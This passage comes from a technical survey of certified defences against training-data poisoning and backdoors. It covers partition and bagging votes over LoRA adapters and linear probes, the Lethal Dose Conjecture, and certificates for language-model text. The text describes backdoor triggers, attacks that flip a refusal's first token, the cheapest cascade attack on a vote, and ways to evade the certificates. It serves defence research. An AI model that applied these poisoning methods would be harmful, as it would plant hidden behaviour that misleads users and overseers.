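The shortcut made the adapters less accurate, though it isn't clear by how much. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points (from 54.4% to 49.8%) with one adapter and by 0.8 points with another trained from a different random seed. Rajput's program also copied the shared cache for each adapter, so the shortcut didn't save the memory one might expect. The cache takes up 940 MB at 8,000 tokens, so twenty voters running at once would need almost 19 GB for the copies.

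The certificate holds only if nothing in the cache that voters share depends on the fine-tuning data. A cache computed with all adapters switched off meets this condition. *LRAgent* (2026) describes a looser scheme for teams of AI agents with different adapters. The agents share most of the cache even though their adapters give the layers slightly different inputs, because the resulting vectors are very similar. The paper does not discuss voting, but if voters shared a cache this way, one voter's adapter could influence the others. A single poisoned example might then affect many votes, and the trainer could lose the guarantee without noticing. Ordinary vLLM avoids the problem by labelling each cached block with the adapter that produced it.

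### Running many adapters in one batch

Even when each voter needs its own pass, k passes can take less than k times as long as one. To generate a token, a graphics processor (GPU) reads all the backbone's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. If it handles many requests as one batch, it reads the weights once for all of them. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that current systems multiply the whole batch by the shared matrix W, compute each request's low-rank correction separately, and add the two. For a vote, the service can put k copies of the input into a batch and assign each copy to a different adapter, whereas full networks cannot share their weights in this way.

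In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of adapters affects the speed of a batch of 256 requests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters took 21.9 milliseconds to produce the next token for every request with eight adapters, and 48.8 milliseconds with 128. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the time rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds. Each step took a little more than twice as long with sixteen times as many adapters. A vote by 128 adapters on two inputs would be a batch of the same size. By contrast, Ghitu and Wicker ran their 500 adapters one after another, and an answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU.

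Part of the slowdown was avoidable, because the standard program reserved enough GPU work for each adapter to handle the entire batch, even if only a few requests used it. With 128 adapters, reserving only as much as the busiest one needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% without changing what the model computes. *LoRazor* also switches adapters off partway through an answer and finishes with the backbone alone. Together, the two changes allowed up to three times as many requests per second as ordinary vLLM, with a relative accuracy loss of about 3%. A vote could also use the second change, as long as the rule for switching off one adapter does not depend on another adapter's shard.

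Batching helps less with long prompts. The GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so one long prompt can already keep its arithmetic units busy, and k copies then take close to k times as long. For a vote on a long document, sharing the prompt's cache or adapting only the last layers is likely to save more than batching. Batching is more useful when the voters write long answers.

Trainers can batch adapters during training as well. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains many adapters at once by giving each its own example in the batch:

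output for adapter t = XₜW + XₜBₜAₜ.

Here Xₜ is the input for adapter t, and Bₜ and Aₜ are its two small matrices, ordered for an input on the left. Each example reaches only its own adapter, as the proof for disjoint shards requires. *ALTO* (2026) divides the work in the same way and groups the small adapter operations. An earlier system started three separate GPU operations per adapter in every layer, which left much of the GPU idle.

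Batched training raises a technical problem for the certificate. On a GPU, the rounding of arithmetic results can depend on batch size, so an extra example in one shard could change the size of a shared batch and slightly alter the adapters for other shards. For the certificate to hold strictly, the trainer needs fixed-size batches or software whose rounding does not depend on what else is in the batch.

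### Narrower networks trained from scratch

Making each network smaller also reduces the computation needed for a vote, even without a backbone. Wang and Feizi divide the width of every layer, which is the number of values it outputs, by √k. A layer with w inputs and w outputs takes about w² multiplications, so each narrow network needs about 1/k as much arithmetic as a wide one. Together, the k narrow networks have about as many weights as one wide network and need about as much arithmetic for a prediction. Training all k should take only 1/k as long as training the wide network, because each example passes through just one narrow network.

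The test used ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and ran on one GPU. The prediction times are for all 50,000 test images, in batches of 128.

| Networks | Width of each | Total training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 32.1 seconds |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 58.9 seconds |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

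Training became faster, but by much less than calculated; the calculated time for 16 networks was about 20 minutes. Prediction time should have stayed at about 15 seconds, but it was eight times as long. Wang and Feizi explain that the first and output layers make up more of the total computation in narrow networks, because computation in these layers shrinks only in proportion to the width. The output layer is especially large here because the task has 1,000 classes. Fixed overhead probably contributed too, since prediction with the 16 networks took only 77.9 seconds in batches of 512.

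The method also limits the practical number of voters. With 1,000 voters, the network width would shrink from 128 to about four, which is very little for recognising photographs. Even with 16 voters, accuracy fell from 53% to 18%. Linear probes do not have to shrink as their number grows, and a thousand of them can still use the features of a full-sized backbone. But narrow networks trained from scratch do not depend on pretraining data, so their certificate covers all the data used to train the classifier.

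## Accuracy and certified radii of linear probes

Once the backbone has computed the features, an extra linear probe takes very little computation, so labelled data limits the number of shards more than computation does. The certified radius can be at most half the number of heads. Each new shard raises this maximum but leaves every head with fewer examples. How many shards a trainer can use therefore depends on how few examples a probe needs, which depends on the backbone.

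### More shards, fewer examples per head

Let p₁ be the share of heads that vote for the winning class and p₂ the share that vote for the runner-up. Apart from rounding and ties, a vote over k disjoint shards has certified radius

r = k(p₁ − p₂) / 2.

When N examples are split into k shards, each head trains on s = N/k of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* points out that if the hash spreads the examples evenly, p₁ and p₂ are close to the probabilities that a head trained on s random examples votes for each of the two classes. Doubling the number of shards therefore enlarges the radius only if the gap p₁ − p₂ shrinks by less than half.

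The trade-off exists even with a perfect backbone. Suppose there are 5,000 photographs in ten equally common classes, and a head recognises trucks if its shard contains at least one truck and otherwise calls them cars. A shard of s photographs has no truck with probability 0.9ˢ.

- With 100 shards of 50 photographs, only about 0.5% of the heads have never seen a truck. The gap is 0.99 and the radius is about 49.
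- With 500 shards of ten photographs, 35% of the heads have never seen one. The gap falls to 0.30, but there are five times as many heads, so the radius rises to about 76.

About 16 photographs per shard works best here, giving a radius of 98. With 1,000 shards of five photographs, 59% of the heads have no truck in their shard, and "car" wins the vote.

Real heads also make mistakes about classes they have seen, and good features reduce those mistakes most when examples are few. Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 in the same three ways for complete networks and for linear classifiers on SimCLR features. (The median radii count inserted or deleted images for the networks, but only changed labels for the linear heads, whose features come from the training images.)

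| Shards | Labelled images per head | Accuracy of one network | Median radius, networks | Accuracy of one linear head | Median radius, linear heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 9 | 89.1% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 5 | 86.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | none | 75.8% | 392 |

A linear head trained on 50 labelled images was much more accurate than a network trained on 1,000. Solving the radius formula for the vote gap gives 0.36 for the networks with 50 shards, where the median radius was nine, and 0.04 with 250 shards, where it was five. The gap fell to a ninth while the number of shards grew fivefold, so the radius shrank. For the linear heads, the gap was about 1 with both 50 and 250 shards, and still 0.78 with 1,000. Their radius was still growing at the largest number of shards tried, so the best number may be higher.

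### How many shards a dataset can support

A trainer who also cares about accuracy without an attack needs a rule for when to stop dividing. Wang and Feizi propose the data-to-complexity ratio,

k_max ≈ N / n,

where n is the number of examples needed to train a single classifier to roughly the accuracy the trainer wants from the vote. To find n, the trainer trains a few heads on small samples, which takes far less work than training a whole vote for each candidate k. The samples should come from trusted data, since the certificate requires that an attacker cannot influence k.

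The rule assumes that a vote is not much more accurate than its members. Wang and Feizi base this on their experiment with reduced ImageNet pictures, which used 16 shards. A network trained on one shard chose the right class out of 1,000 in 10.9% of cases, the vote did so in 18.3%, and a network trained on all the data did so in 52.5%. When an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the top 100, these figures rose to 72.3%, 83.2% and 97.0%. In both cases, voting recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to partitioning.

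Voting helps much more in other settings. When Levine and Feizi divided MNIST into 3,000 shards of 20 digits, a single network was 49.5% accurate and the vote was 93.4% accurate. Requiring each network to be accurate would have limited them to far fewer shards and a smaller median certified radius than the 509 they achieved. Wang and Feizi call a single head's accuracy a pessimistic estimate of the vote's. The gap depends on whether the heads make different mistakes, and heads that share a backbone may be especially likely to make the same ones.

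### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the same ratio N/n limits every possible defence. Formally, n is the smallest number of clean examples some learner needs to predict the most likely label of an input x with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any dataset size N, an attacker can reduce the probability of that prediction to the level of random guessing by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples.

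Intuitively, if one example in every n is poisoned, a sample of n examples, just large enough to learn from, will contain about one poisoned example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves the statement for three idealised tasks. C is the number of classes in each task, and the figures omit constant factors.

| Task | Clean examples needed | Poisoned examples that defeat any learner |
|---|---|---|
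| Perfect features: each class forms its own cluster, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels | C | N / C |
| Pure memorisation: m unrelated inputs, each with its own label | m | N / m |
| Each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points | C / Δ | NΔ / C |

In the last row, Δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much closer the input is to the centre of its own class than to the next closest centre. An input near the boundary has a small Δ, so it needs more clean examples and tolerates fewer poisoned ones.

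The paper also proves two general facts that support the limit. If two data distributions differ by a share δ, a learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about δN examples. The limit has not been proved for every classification task.

The ordinary voting theorem gives a counterpart to this limit that does not depend on the conjecture. If N/n heads, each trained on n examples, favor the right class by a fraction g of the votes, their vote is certified against about gN/(2n) changes to the training data. If the conjecture holds, a vote over the most data-efficient heads is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, though that constant could be large enough to matter in practice.

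The task with perfect features is the most relevant to a frozen backbone because it shows that better features cannot raise the radius indefinitely. STL-10 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker swaps the labels of a random half of the trucks and a random half of the cars, 500 changes in all, even a learner that separates the two classes perfectly can no longer tell which is which. In general, about N/C label changes are enough to do this. Levine and Feizi's classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s came close to this limit, with 5,952 certified label changes out of about 6,503 possible.

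The argument applies only to learners that get the meaning of the labels from the training data. The paper's proofs exclude learners that ignore the labels, such as one that always gives the same answer. For the same reason, the limit does not apply to CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which gets the class names from its text encoder.

If the conjecture is right, using a learner that needs fewer examples should strengthen the defence. The paper tests this with complete networks by adding a standard set of image distortions during training. The networks then needed about half as many images for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as many on German traffic signs. With correspondingly more shards, the vote withstood about twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. A pretrained backbone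 should also reduce the number of examples needed, and strengthen the defence much more than the distortions did.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that, for some data distributions, an attacker who poisons a share η of the data can raise any learner's error on a targeted input by at least a constant times √(dη), where d measures the richness of the family of classifiers. For two-class linear classifiers on 1,024 features, d is 1,025, so in the worst case poisoning 0.1% of the data already does substantial damage. Probes on CLIP features have certified robustness to much larger shares. Real classes are far better separated in CLIP's features than in the worst case, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many examples a probe needs.

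### Bagged probes on CLIP

Liu and colleagues ran the fullest test of linear probes on an outside backbone. They drew 1,000 random subsamples of each dataset, trained a probe on CLIP features for each subsample, and computed the bagging certificate with a 0.1% chance of error. For comparison, they did the same with 1,000 ResNet-18 image networks trained from scratch. The table gives their results, with radii averaged over correctly classified test images.

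| | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Training images | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Accuracy, bagged networks | 55.9% | 56.6% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy, bagged probes | 97.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Average radius, bagged networks | 5.0 | 20.7 | 0.06 |
| Average radius, bagged probes | 70.3 | 359 | 19.5 |
| Radius as a share of the training set, networks | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.00006% |
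| Radius as a share of the training set, probes | 1.4% | 0.72% | 0.02% |

The average radius grew by a factor of 14 on STL-10, 17 on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks had almost no guarantee to begin with. These factors understate the gain because the probes also classified many more images correctly. If misclassified images are given a radius of zero, the average on CIFAR-10 rises from about 12 to 326.

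The improvement comes from the features, not the simplicity of the heads. Liu and colleagues also bagged linear classifiers on raw pixels, and these classifiers reached accuracies of 35.2%, 35.8% and 7.1%, with average radii of 3.7, 21.2 and 0.001.

The probes' average radii are still far below the limit of about N/C changed labels, which is 500 for STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They are 14% of the limit on STL-10, 4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 7% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap is unavoidable for any vote, as the example with a perfect backbone showed, but a better encoder could probably narrow it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

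#### What the certificate costs in accuracy

Bagging lowers accuracy because each voter is trained on so little data. The next table compares the vote with a single classifier trained on all the data.

| | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe on all the data | 98.5% | 95.4% | 75.1% |
| Bagged probes | 97.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Loss in percentage points | 0.6 | 4.7 | 12.2 |
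| One network on all the data | 75.5% | 95.3% | 51.6% |
| Bagged networks | 55.9% | 56.6% | 7.2% |
| Loss in percentage points | 19.6 | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The backbone's contribution is clearest on CIFAR-10. With all 50,000 images, a network trained from scratch is as accurate as a probe on CLIP features, but when both are trained on small subsamples, the probes are 34 points more accurate.

Probes still lose noticeable accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the vote's error rate is 9.3%, about twice the single probe's 4.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet the vote misclassifies one more image in eight than the single probe, and its average certified radius is about 20 of the 100,000 training images. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the trainer thinks an attack of about that size is fairly likely.

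Some of the accuracy loss comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the subsample size. They tried 10, 30, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 images and kept the size with the largest average radius. In their tests on STL-10, accuracy rose steadily with subsample size. The average radius first rose, because the probes became more accurate, and then fell, because more subsamples contained poison. A trainer who expects only a few poisoned examples could use larger subsamples and regain some accuracy. Training more probes raised the radius but hardly changed accuracy.

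The bagging formula narrows down which subsample sizes worked best. On STL-10, probes trained on 50 images could certify at most 68 changes even if every possible probe agreed. The average radius was 70.3, so the best size must have been 10 or 30. Likewise, subsamples of 100 on CIFAR-10 could certify at most 345 changes, less than the average radius of 359, so the probes there were trained on 50 images or fewer. Together they reached 90.7% accuracy, though each was trained on at most a thousandth of the training set, which strongly suggests that a probe on CLIP needs very little data.

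#### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

On STL-10, fully fine-tuned encoders did only slightly better as voters than linear probes, which leave the backbone unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that 1,000 fine-tuned encoders reached 98.2% accuracy and an average radius of 71.0, compared with 97.9% and 70.3 for the probes.

They made this comparison for bagging only on STL-10, where there was little left to gain. With all the training data, a fine-tuned encoder beat a probe on CIFAR-10 (97.3% to 95.4%) and Tiny-ImageNet (78.5% to 75.1%) but lost on STL-10 (97.0% to 98.5%), probably because it overfitted the 5,000 images. Voters with only a few dozen images each would have even less data for adapting the encoder, so the advantage on the larger datasets might not hold when they vote, though this is an untested guess.

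#### Stronger encoders

OpenAI released the CLIP encoder used in this experiment in 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a stronger one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied votes over heads on frozen features in 2026, but they reused Levine and Feizi's SimCLR features for CIFAR-10 and certified only against changed labels. Their results show that the certified radius depends on more than the backbone. With 1,000 shards of CIFAR-10, one set of strongly regularised heads had a median radius of 173 under the usual voting certificate, while Levine and Feizi's linear classifiers had reached 392 on the same features.

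In 2025, Lai and colleagues included a partition vote among their baselines for models such as CLIP, but they tested it on few-shot tasks, where the training set is too small to split into many shards. The choice of certificate also affects both radius and accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a nearest-neighbour vote on the same CLIP features had larger certified radii than the probes but lower accuracy.

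A stronger encoder could hardly improve accuracy on STL-10. It could help more on tasks like Tiny-ImageNet, where the single probe misclassifies a quarter of the images and the vote misclassifies more than a third. But however good the features are, the number of classes limits how small the shards can be, unless the heads get information about the classes from another source.

### Errors that all the heads share

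Voting corrects mistakes that differ from head to head, but not mistakes that come from the backbone.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) puts this in a short formula. Let q be the probability that a head trained on random data misclassifies a given input, once the backbone is fixed. If the heads train independently, all k of them are wrong with probability qᵏ. But q depends on the backbone. Averaged over the backbones the trainer might have picked, the probability that all k heads fail together is

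E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ,

where the right-hand side is the probability if every head had its own independently trained backbone.

Sharing a backbone can make heads much more likely to fail together. Suppose that for some photograph, q is 1% on nine backbones out of ten and 90% on the tenth. Three heads all fail in about 0.1% of cases if they have separate backbones, but in 7.3% if they share one. With hundreds of heads on a shared backbone, the vote is wrong about 10% of the time, which is the chance of having picked the bad backbone. Adding shards or retraining the heads would not help.

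Levine and Feizi's figures suggest that shared errors are common in practice. With 50 shards of CIFAR-10, linear heads on SimCLR features misclassified 10.9% of the test images on average, and their vote misclassified 9.1%. For complete networks, voting reduced the error from 43.6% to 29.8%. Using more shards did not reduce the error of the vote over linear heads, which was 9.7% with 250 shards and 11.0% with 1,000. Most of these errors are probably on the same images each time, ones that the features place near the wrong class.

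The problem seems to get worse on unfamiliar images. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) trained linear probes on an open version of CLIP, each on its own random tenth of the training data. On altered images, such as blurred or pixelated versions of CIFAR-10, the probes became less accurate but still agreed with one another much more than their accuracy would suggest, which means they were making the same mistakes. Training on different data, the only difference between voters in a partition, did little to make the probes' errors differ.

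Shared errors do not always reduce the certificate. Imagine 100 heads on a task with two classes, each head right 80% of the time.

- If the heads always agree, the vote is right on 80% of the inputs, and every one of those has a radius of about 50.
- If their mistakes are independent, nearly every input gets about 80 correct votes. The vote is then right almost always, but the typical radius is only 30.

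Independent heads do better than identical heads against 20 poisoned examples but worse against 40. Levine and Feizi found a milder form of this tradeoff on MNIST, with 3,000 heads on features learned from the images. Giving every head the same random seed instead of a different one lowered the vote's accuracy from 93.9% to 91.6% but raised the median radius from 645 to 663. The average head also became slightly more accurate, for no obvious reason, so greater agreement between heads may not explain the whole increase in radius. Probes on a strong backbone resemble identical heads. Their certified accuracy stays nearly flat as the attack grows, at a level set by which inputs the backbone represents poorly.

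To raise that level, the trainer has to make the heads differ in more than their data. In the CLIP experiments, probes disagreed more on altered images when each started from different random weights. This effect presumably depends on stopping training early, because fully trained probes end up nearly the same whatever the seed. When Levine and Feizi varied the seeds of their linear heads on CIFAR-10, accuracy and radius barely changed.

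Using several backbones is more promising. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the more two models' training methods differed, the more test images only one of them classified correctly. A trainer could put a third of the shards on each of three backbones with different architectures and pretraining data. Each fine-tuning example would still affect only one head, so the voting theorem would apply unchanged, but each prediction would need three backbone passes instead of one.

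Using several backbones would also limit the harm from a single bad one. Suppose there are 300 heads, and a backdoor in one backbone makes its 100 heads vote "car" for a truck. If the other 200 vote "truck", the ensemble still predicts "truck", with a certified radius of about 50. The benefit would be smaller if the three backbones were pretrained on mostly the same web images, since an attacker who poisoned those images could affect all three.

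## LoRA adapters and generated text

A linear probe chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model with an adapter usually has to generate text, which may run to hundreds of tokens. Earlier work on language certified only labels. Ghitu and Wicker's 2026 paper is the main attempt to certify generated text with a vote over shards.

### Earlier work: labels for texts

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of the training texts into groups instead of dividing up the texts. It hashes each word, so a given word always lands in the same group. With seven groups, each training text becomes seven shorter ones that keep the original label, and *TextGuard* trains one classifier on each group. A new text is split the same way before the classifiers vote. Within each group, the method sorts the words into a fixed order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

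A trigger of two words can then reach at most two of the seven classifiers, however many training texts contain it. Ordinary shards do badly against such an attack. One dataset, for detecting toxic language, has 5,823 training texts. An attacker who poisons 1% of them changes 58 texts, and a vote would need at least 116 shards to withstand that many. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the texts with a one-word trigger, TextGuard's certified accuracy was 60% on this dataset, 36% on a sentiment task and 75% on news topics. The certified accuracy of Deep Partition Aggregation and bagging was 0% on all three.

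TextGuard also guarantees that a text gets the same label with and without the trigger, which a certificate over shards does not. But it only works for very short triggers. With seven groups on the toxic-language task, and an attacker who doesn't change labels, certified accuracy fell from 64% for one trigger word to 15% for three. If the attacker changes labels, the certificate is relative to a classifier trained on the same false labels, so it doesn't cover the damage those labels do. Each voter was a complete BERT classifier. The method would not work for generating text, since a model trained on sorted fragments cannot learn to write sentences.

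*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several defences for text classifiers and found that a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation was the most effective. The variant's main drawback was that it required training k models.

### Why text needs its own certificate

If the heads vote on whole answers, every possible answer becomes a label, and there are too many labels. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Five hundred heads could easily write 500 different answers, in which case the vote would have no margin and could not certify anything.

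Voting on one token at a time avoids this problem, but each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so changing one token changes the input for every later token. If an attacker changes an opening "Sorry" to "Sure", the rest of the answer will change too, and a certificate for the tenth token that was computed with the original first nine no longer applies.

Many changes to a text are also harmless, such as replacing "I can't help" with "I cannot help". Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. An answer's first L tokens are *stable* against r changes to the training data if no such changes can alter any of them. An answer is *valid* against r changes if no such changes can make the model produce a particular harmful output. An attack can break stability without breaking validity, for example by rewording a refusal.

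### Targeted Partition Aggregation

The ordinary voting theorem already certifies the stability of a single token. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which counts how many heads an attacker must change to make one specific token win the vote.

Suppose 20 adapters vote on the first token of an answer to a dangerous request. Twelve vote for "Sorry", six for "I" and two for "Sure". Changing two votes cannot alter the winner, because "Sorry" would still lead "I" by at least ten votes to eight. Changing a third could produce a tie at nine, so the token is stable against three changes only if ties favour "Sorry".

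The attacker needs more changes to make "Sure" win. Moving five votes from "Sorry" to "Sure" leaves both with seven. Moving a sixth gives "Sure" eight votes, with six each for "Sorry" and "I". If ties go against "Sure", the harmful token cannot win with five or fewer changes.

When several tokens are popular, the attacker has to overtake all of them. Ghitu and Wicker describe the cheapest attack as a cascade. The attacker takes votes from the leading token until it is level with the next, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, and gives every vote to the target. The number of changes needed is easy to compute. Let v_t be the target's votes and v_b the votes for any other token b. After q changes, the target has v_t + q votes, so every other token must have at most v_t + q − 1. The attacker can take away only q votes in total, so the smallest sufficient q is the smallest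 one for which

Σ max(0, v_b − (v_t + q − 1)) ≤ q,

where the sum runs over all tokens except the target.

If three tokens have 9, 8 and 3 votes, four changed votes would be enough for the last token to overtake the leader, but overtaking both other tokens takes five.

### From one token to a whole answer

#### Token by token

In the basic method, every head receives the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, then votes on the next token. The winning token is added to the text. The certified radius of the first L tokens is the smallest of their individual radii.

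The proof goes one token at a time. If r changes cannot alter the first token, the heads receive the same text before voting on the second, with or without the attack. If the second vote also has radius r, the same holds for the third. The argument stops at the first token whose radius is too small, because an attacker who changes that token changes the input to all later votes, and the radii computed for those votes no longer apply.

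For validity, the heads read the harmful text instead. To test the phrase "mix bleach with ammonia", the trainer supplies the phrase up to each token and counts the changes needed to make the heads produce that token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number over all the tokens. This is more cautious than necessary for a single phrase, because the attacker has to force every token in it. If "mix" takes two changes and "ammonia" takes eight, the whole phrase takes at least eight.

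A more serious limit is that the certificate covers only the exact wording tested. An attacker could still teach the model to write "combine ammonia and bleach", or to put the original phrase after a different opening sentence. Validity is most useful when someone can list all the harmful outputs, as with commands or the names of software tools.

#### Phrase by phrase

Token-by-token voting is slow because all the heads must finish each token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each head generate several tokens independently before voting on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, a 60-token answer needs 12 votes instead of 60, though each head still generates the same number of tokens.

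Votes are more scattered for longer phrases. If each head independently picks the most popular next token 95% of the time, about 77% of the heads write the most popular five-token phrase, but only about 36% write the most popular twenty-token phrase. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) notes that exact agreement between models is extremely rare when many different answers are plausible. Scattered votes weaken validity as well as stability. If 20 heads write 20 different phrases, changing two heads is enough to make a harmful phrase win.

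In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from token-by-token voting. Stability improved noticeably for the next fifteen tokens. Ghitu and Wicker found that by then the models had often settled into a standard refusal, so they all wrote the same thing. This agreement is real, but it is weak evidence about answers with more content. It also doesn't make up for an unstable opening, because the radius of a complete answer is never larger than that of its least stable part.

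#### Several turns

If a user asks "Are you sure?" after a dangerous answer, the attack succeeds only if the model repeats that answer. Ghitu and Wicker use this to strengthen the certificate, because the same poisoned examples have to work on every turn, and heads that are decisive on one turn may not be decisive on another. They adapt the collective certificate, which bounds how many predictions can fail together, to both stability and validity.

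The experiments used batches of 100 test prompts, not conversations. In a real conversation, the input for the second turn includes the first answer, so a successful attack on the first turn makes the second turn easier to attack. It has yet to be tested whether an attacker must spread a fixed budget across turns.

The optimisation problem for validity, as printed, also conflicts with its proof in two places. It lets the attacker change only heads that already vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof excludes exactly those heads. It also maximises the number of prompts that fail, but the theorem gives this maximum as the number that survive. Both may be mistakes in writing up a correct program, but the collective results below are hard to rely on until someone has checked the code.

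### Choosing a tool with 500 adapters

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test is the tool-use experiment, which has 50,000 examples involving 150 tools, split into 500 shards of 100 examples each. The adapters have rank 8, and the backbone is OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with a billion parameters. Training and setting up the whole ensemble took less than two hours on one GPU.

| | Adapters in all 16 layers | Adapters in the last 3 layers | No fine-tuning |
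|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Median radius (examples) | 249 | 163 | – |
| Radius as a share of the data | 0.5% | 0.33% | – |
| Time per response on one GPU | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds at best | 0.3 seconds |

The test counts every other valid tool as a harmful output, so it is close to an ordinary stability test, in which the runner-up determines the radius. It makes little use of the new method's ability to single out one target.

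A median radius of 249 is almost the largest possible with 500 adapters. At least 496 of them must have picked the same tool for the median prompt, yet the vote was wrong on a third of the prompts. If the median covers the whole test set, either some of the wrong answers were nearly unanimous, or every nearly unanimous answer was right and the vote was right on only about a third of the other prompts. Ghitu and Wicker do not report certified accuracy, which would show which of these happened.

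The agreement is also surprising given how little training data each adapter had. If all 150 tools were equally common, a shard of 100 examples would contain no example of a given tool about half the time. The adapters could hardly agree so well if they had to learn each tool's purpose from their shards, so the backbone probably infers it from the prompt. Fine-tuning would then teach the adapters something general, such as how to write a correct call. This would explain how 500 shards can work for 150 tools, but it also means the adapters probably inherit the backbone's mistakes about particular tools.

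The radius is large in absolute terms. Each tool has 333 examples on average, so an attacker could corrupt almost three quarters of a typical tool's examples while staying below the radius.

The response time is a bigger obstacle. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running all the adapters in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Adapting only the last three layers reduces the computation, but it lost almost half of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

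### Preference tuning with 20 adapters

The other main experiment is on alignment training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker used Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, with three open models of one to four billion parameters. They divided the data into 20 shards and trained a voter on each with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The voters were again LoRA adapters, this time of rank 64. They stored the backbone's weights in reduced precision, at eight bits for the two smaller models and four for the largest.

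With 20 heads, the radius is at most ten. The table shows how often the first token was certified as stable and how many tokens on average were stable from the start of the answer.

| Model and vote | First token stable, 1 change | First token stable, 9 changes | Stable tokens, 1 change | Stable tokens, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
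| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

Stability against nine changes is demanding because all the adapters, or all but one, have to agree. Run-Off Election, which adds a second round between the two leading tokens, did much better than the plain vote. Its perfect score against one change implies that no test prompt split all the votes almost equally between two tokens, since a run-off can't help in that case.

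The stable stretches are only six to eight tokens long, enough to guarantee that an answer opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" but not what comes next. This still has some value, because many attacks work by changing the first token of a refusal. But for a longer answer, the certificate covers hardly any of the content, even against one poisoned example.

Later tokens also seem to be less stable than the first. If every token were as likely to be stable as the first, OLMo's stable stretch would average about 18 tokens under the plain vote, provided the answers were long enough, but it averaged six. One possible reason is that the program may have compared stored answers position by position, so that a model that began with one extra word would be out of step from then on. The main text describes the models voting on each token in turn, but the appendix says that for stability, each model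 wrote its answer to a prompt once and the program stored it. Comparing stored answers this way would still give a correct certificate, since each answer depends on only one shard, but having the models vote on each next token of a shared text might give longer stable stretches.

#### Ruling out harmful answers

The validity results are better. Each example in the preference data pairs a harmless answer with a more helpful but possibly unsafe one, which Ghitu and Wicker used as the target. They assumed that the model had already written the first part of the target and asked whether an attacker could make the model continue it.

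Without the collective method, the first token was valid against one change for every test prompt on all three models. It was valid against nine changes for 55% of prompts on OLMo, 26% on Gemma and 39% on Qwen. On average, the certificate ruled out the unsafe text for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and for eight or nine tokens against nine changes. Validity lasts longer than stability because the attacker has to make one particular token win, and that token usually starts with few votes.

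The collective method raised the figures for nine changes to between 93% and 99%, and the length to between 21 and 23 tokens. It raised stability by at most about nine percentage points. It is unclear why validity improved so much more, which is another reason to check the program behind these numbers.

#### The vote against a real backdoor

Ghitu and Wicker also planted the backdoor described earlier, in which a trigger phrase makes the model mention a chosen name or topic. They tried four targets on the three models at two levels of randomness, and the vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. On Qwen with immigration as the target, for example, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma was harder to attack even without the vote, and its highest rate fell from 13.3% to 1.1%.

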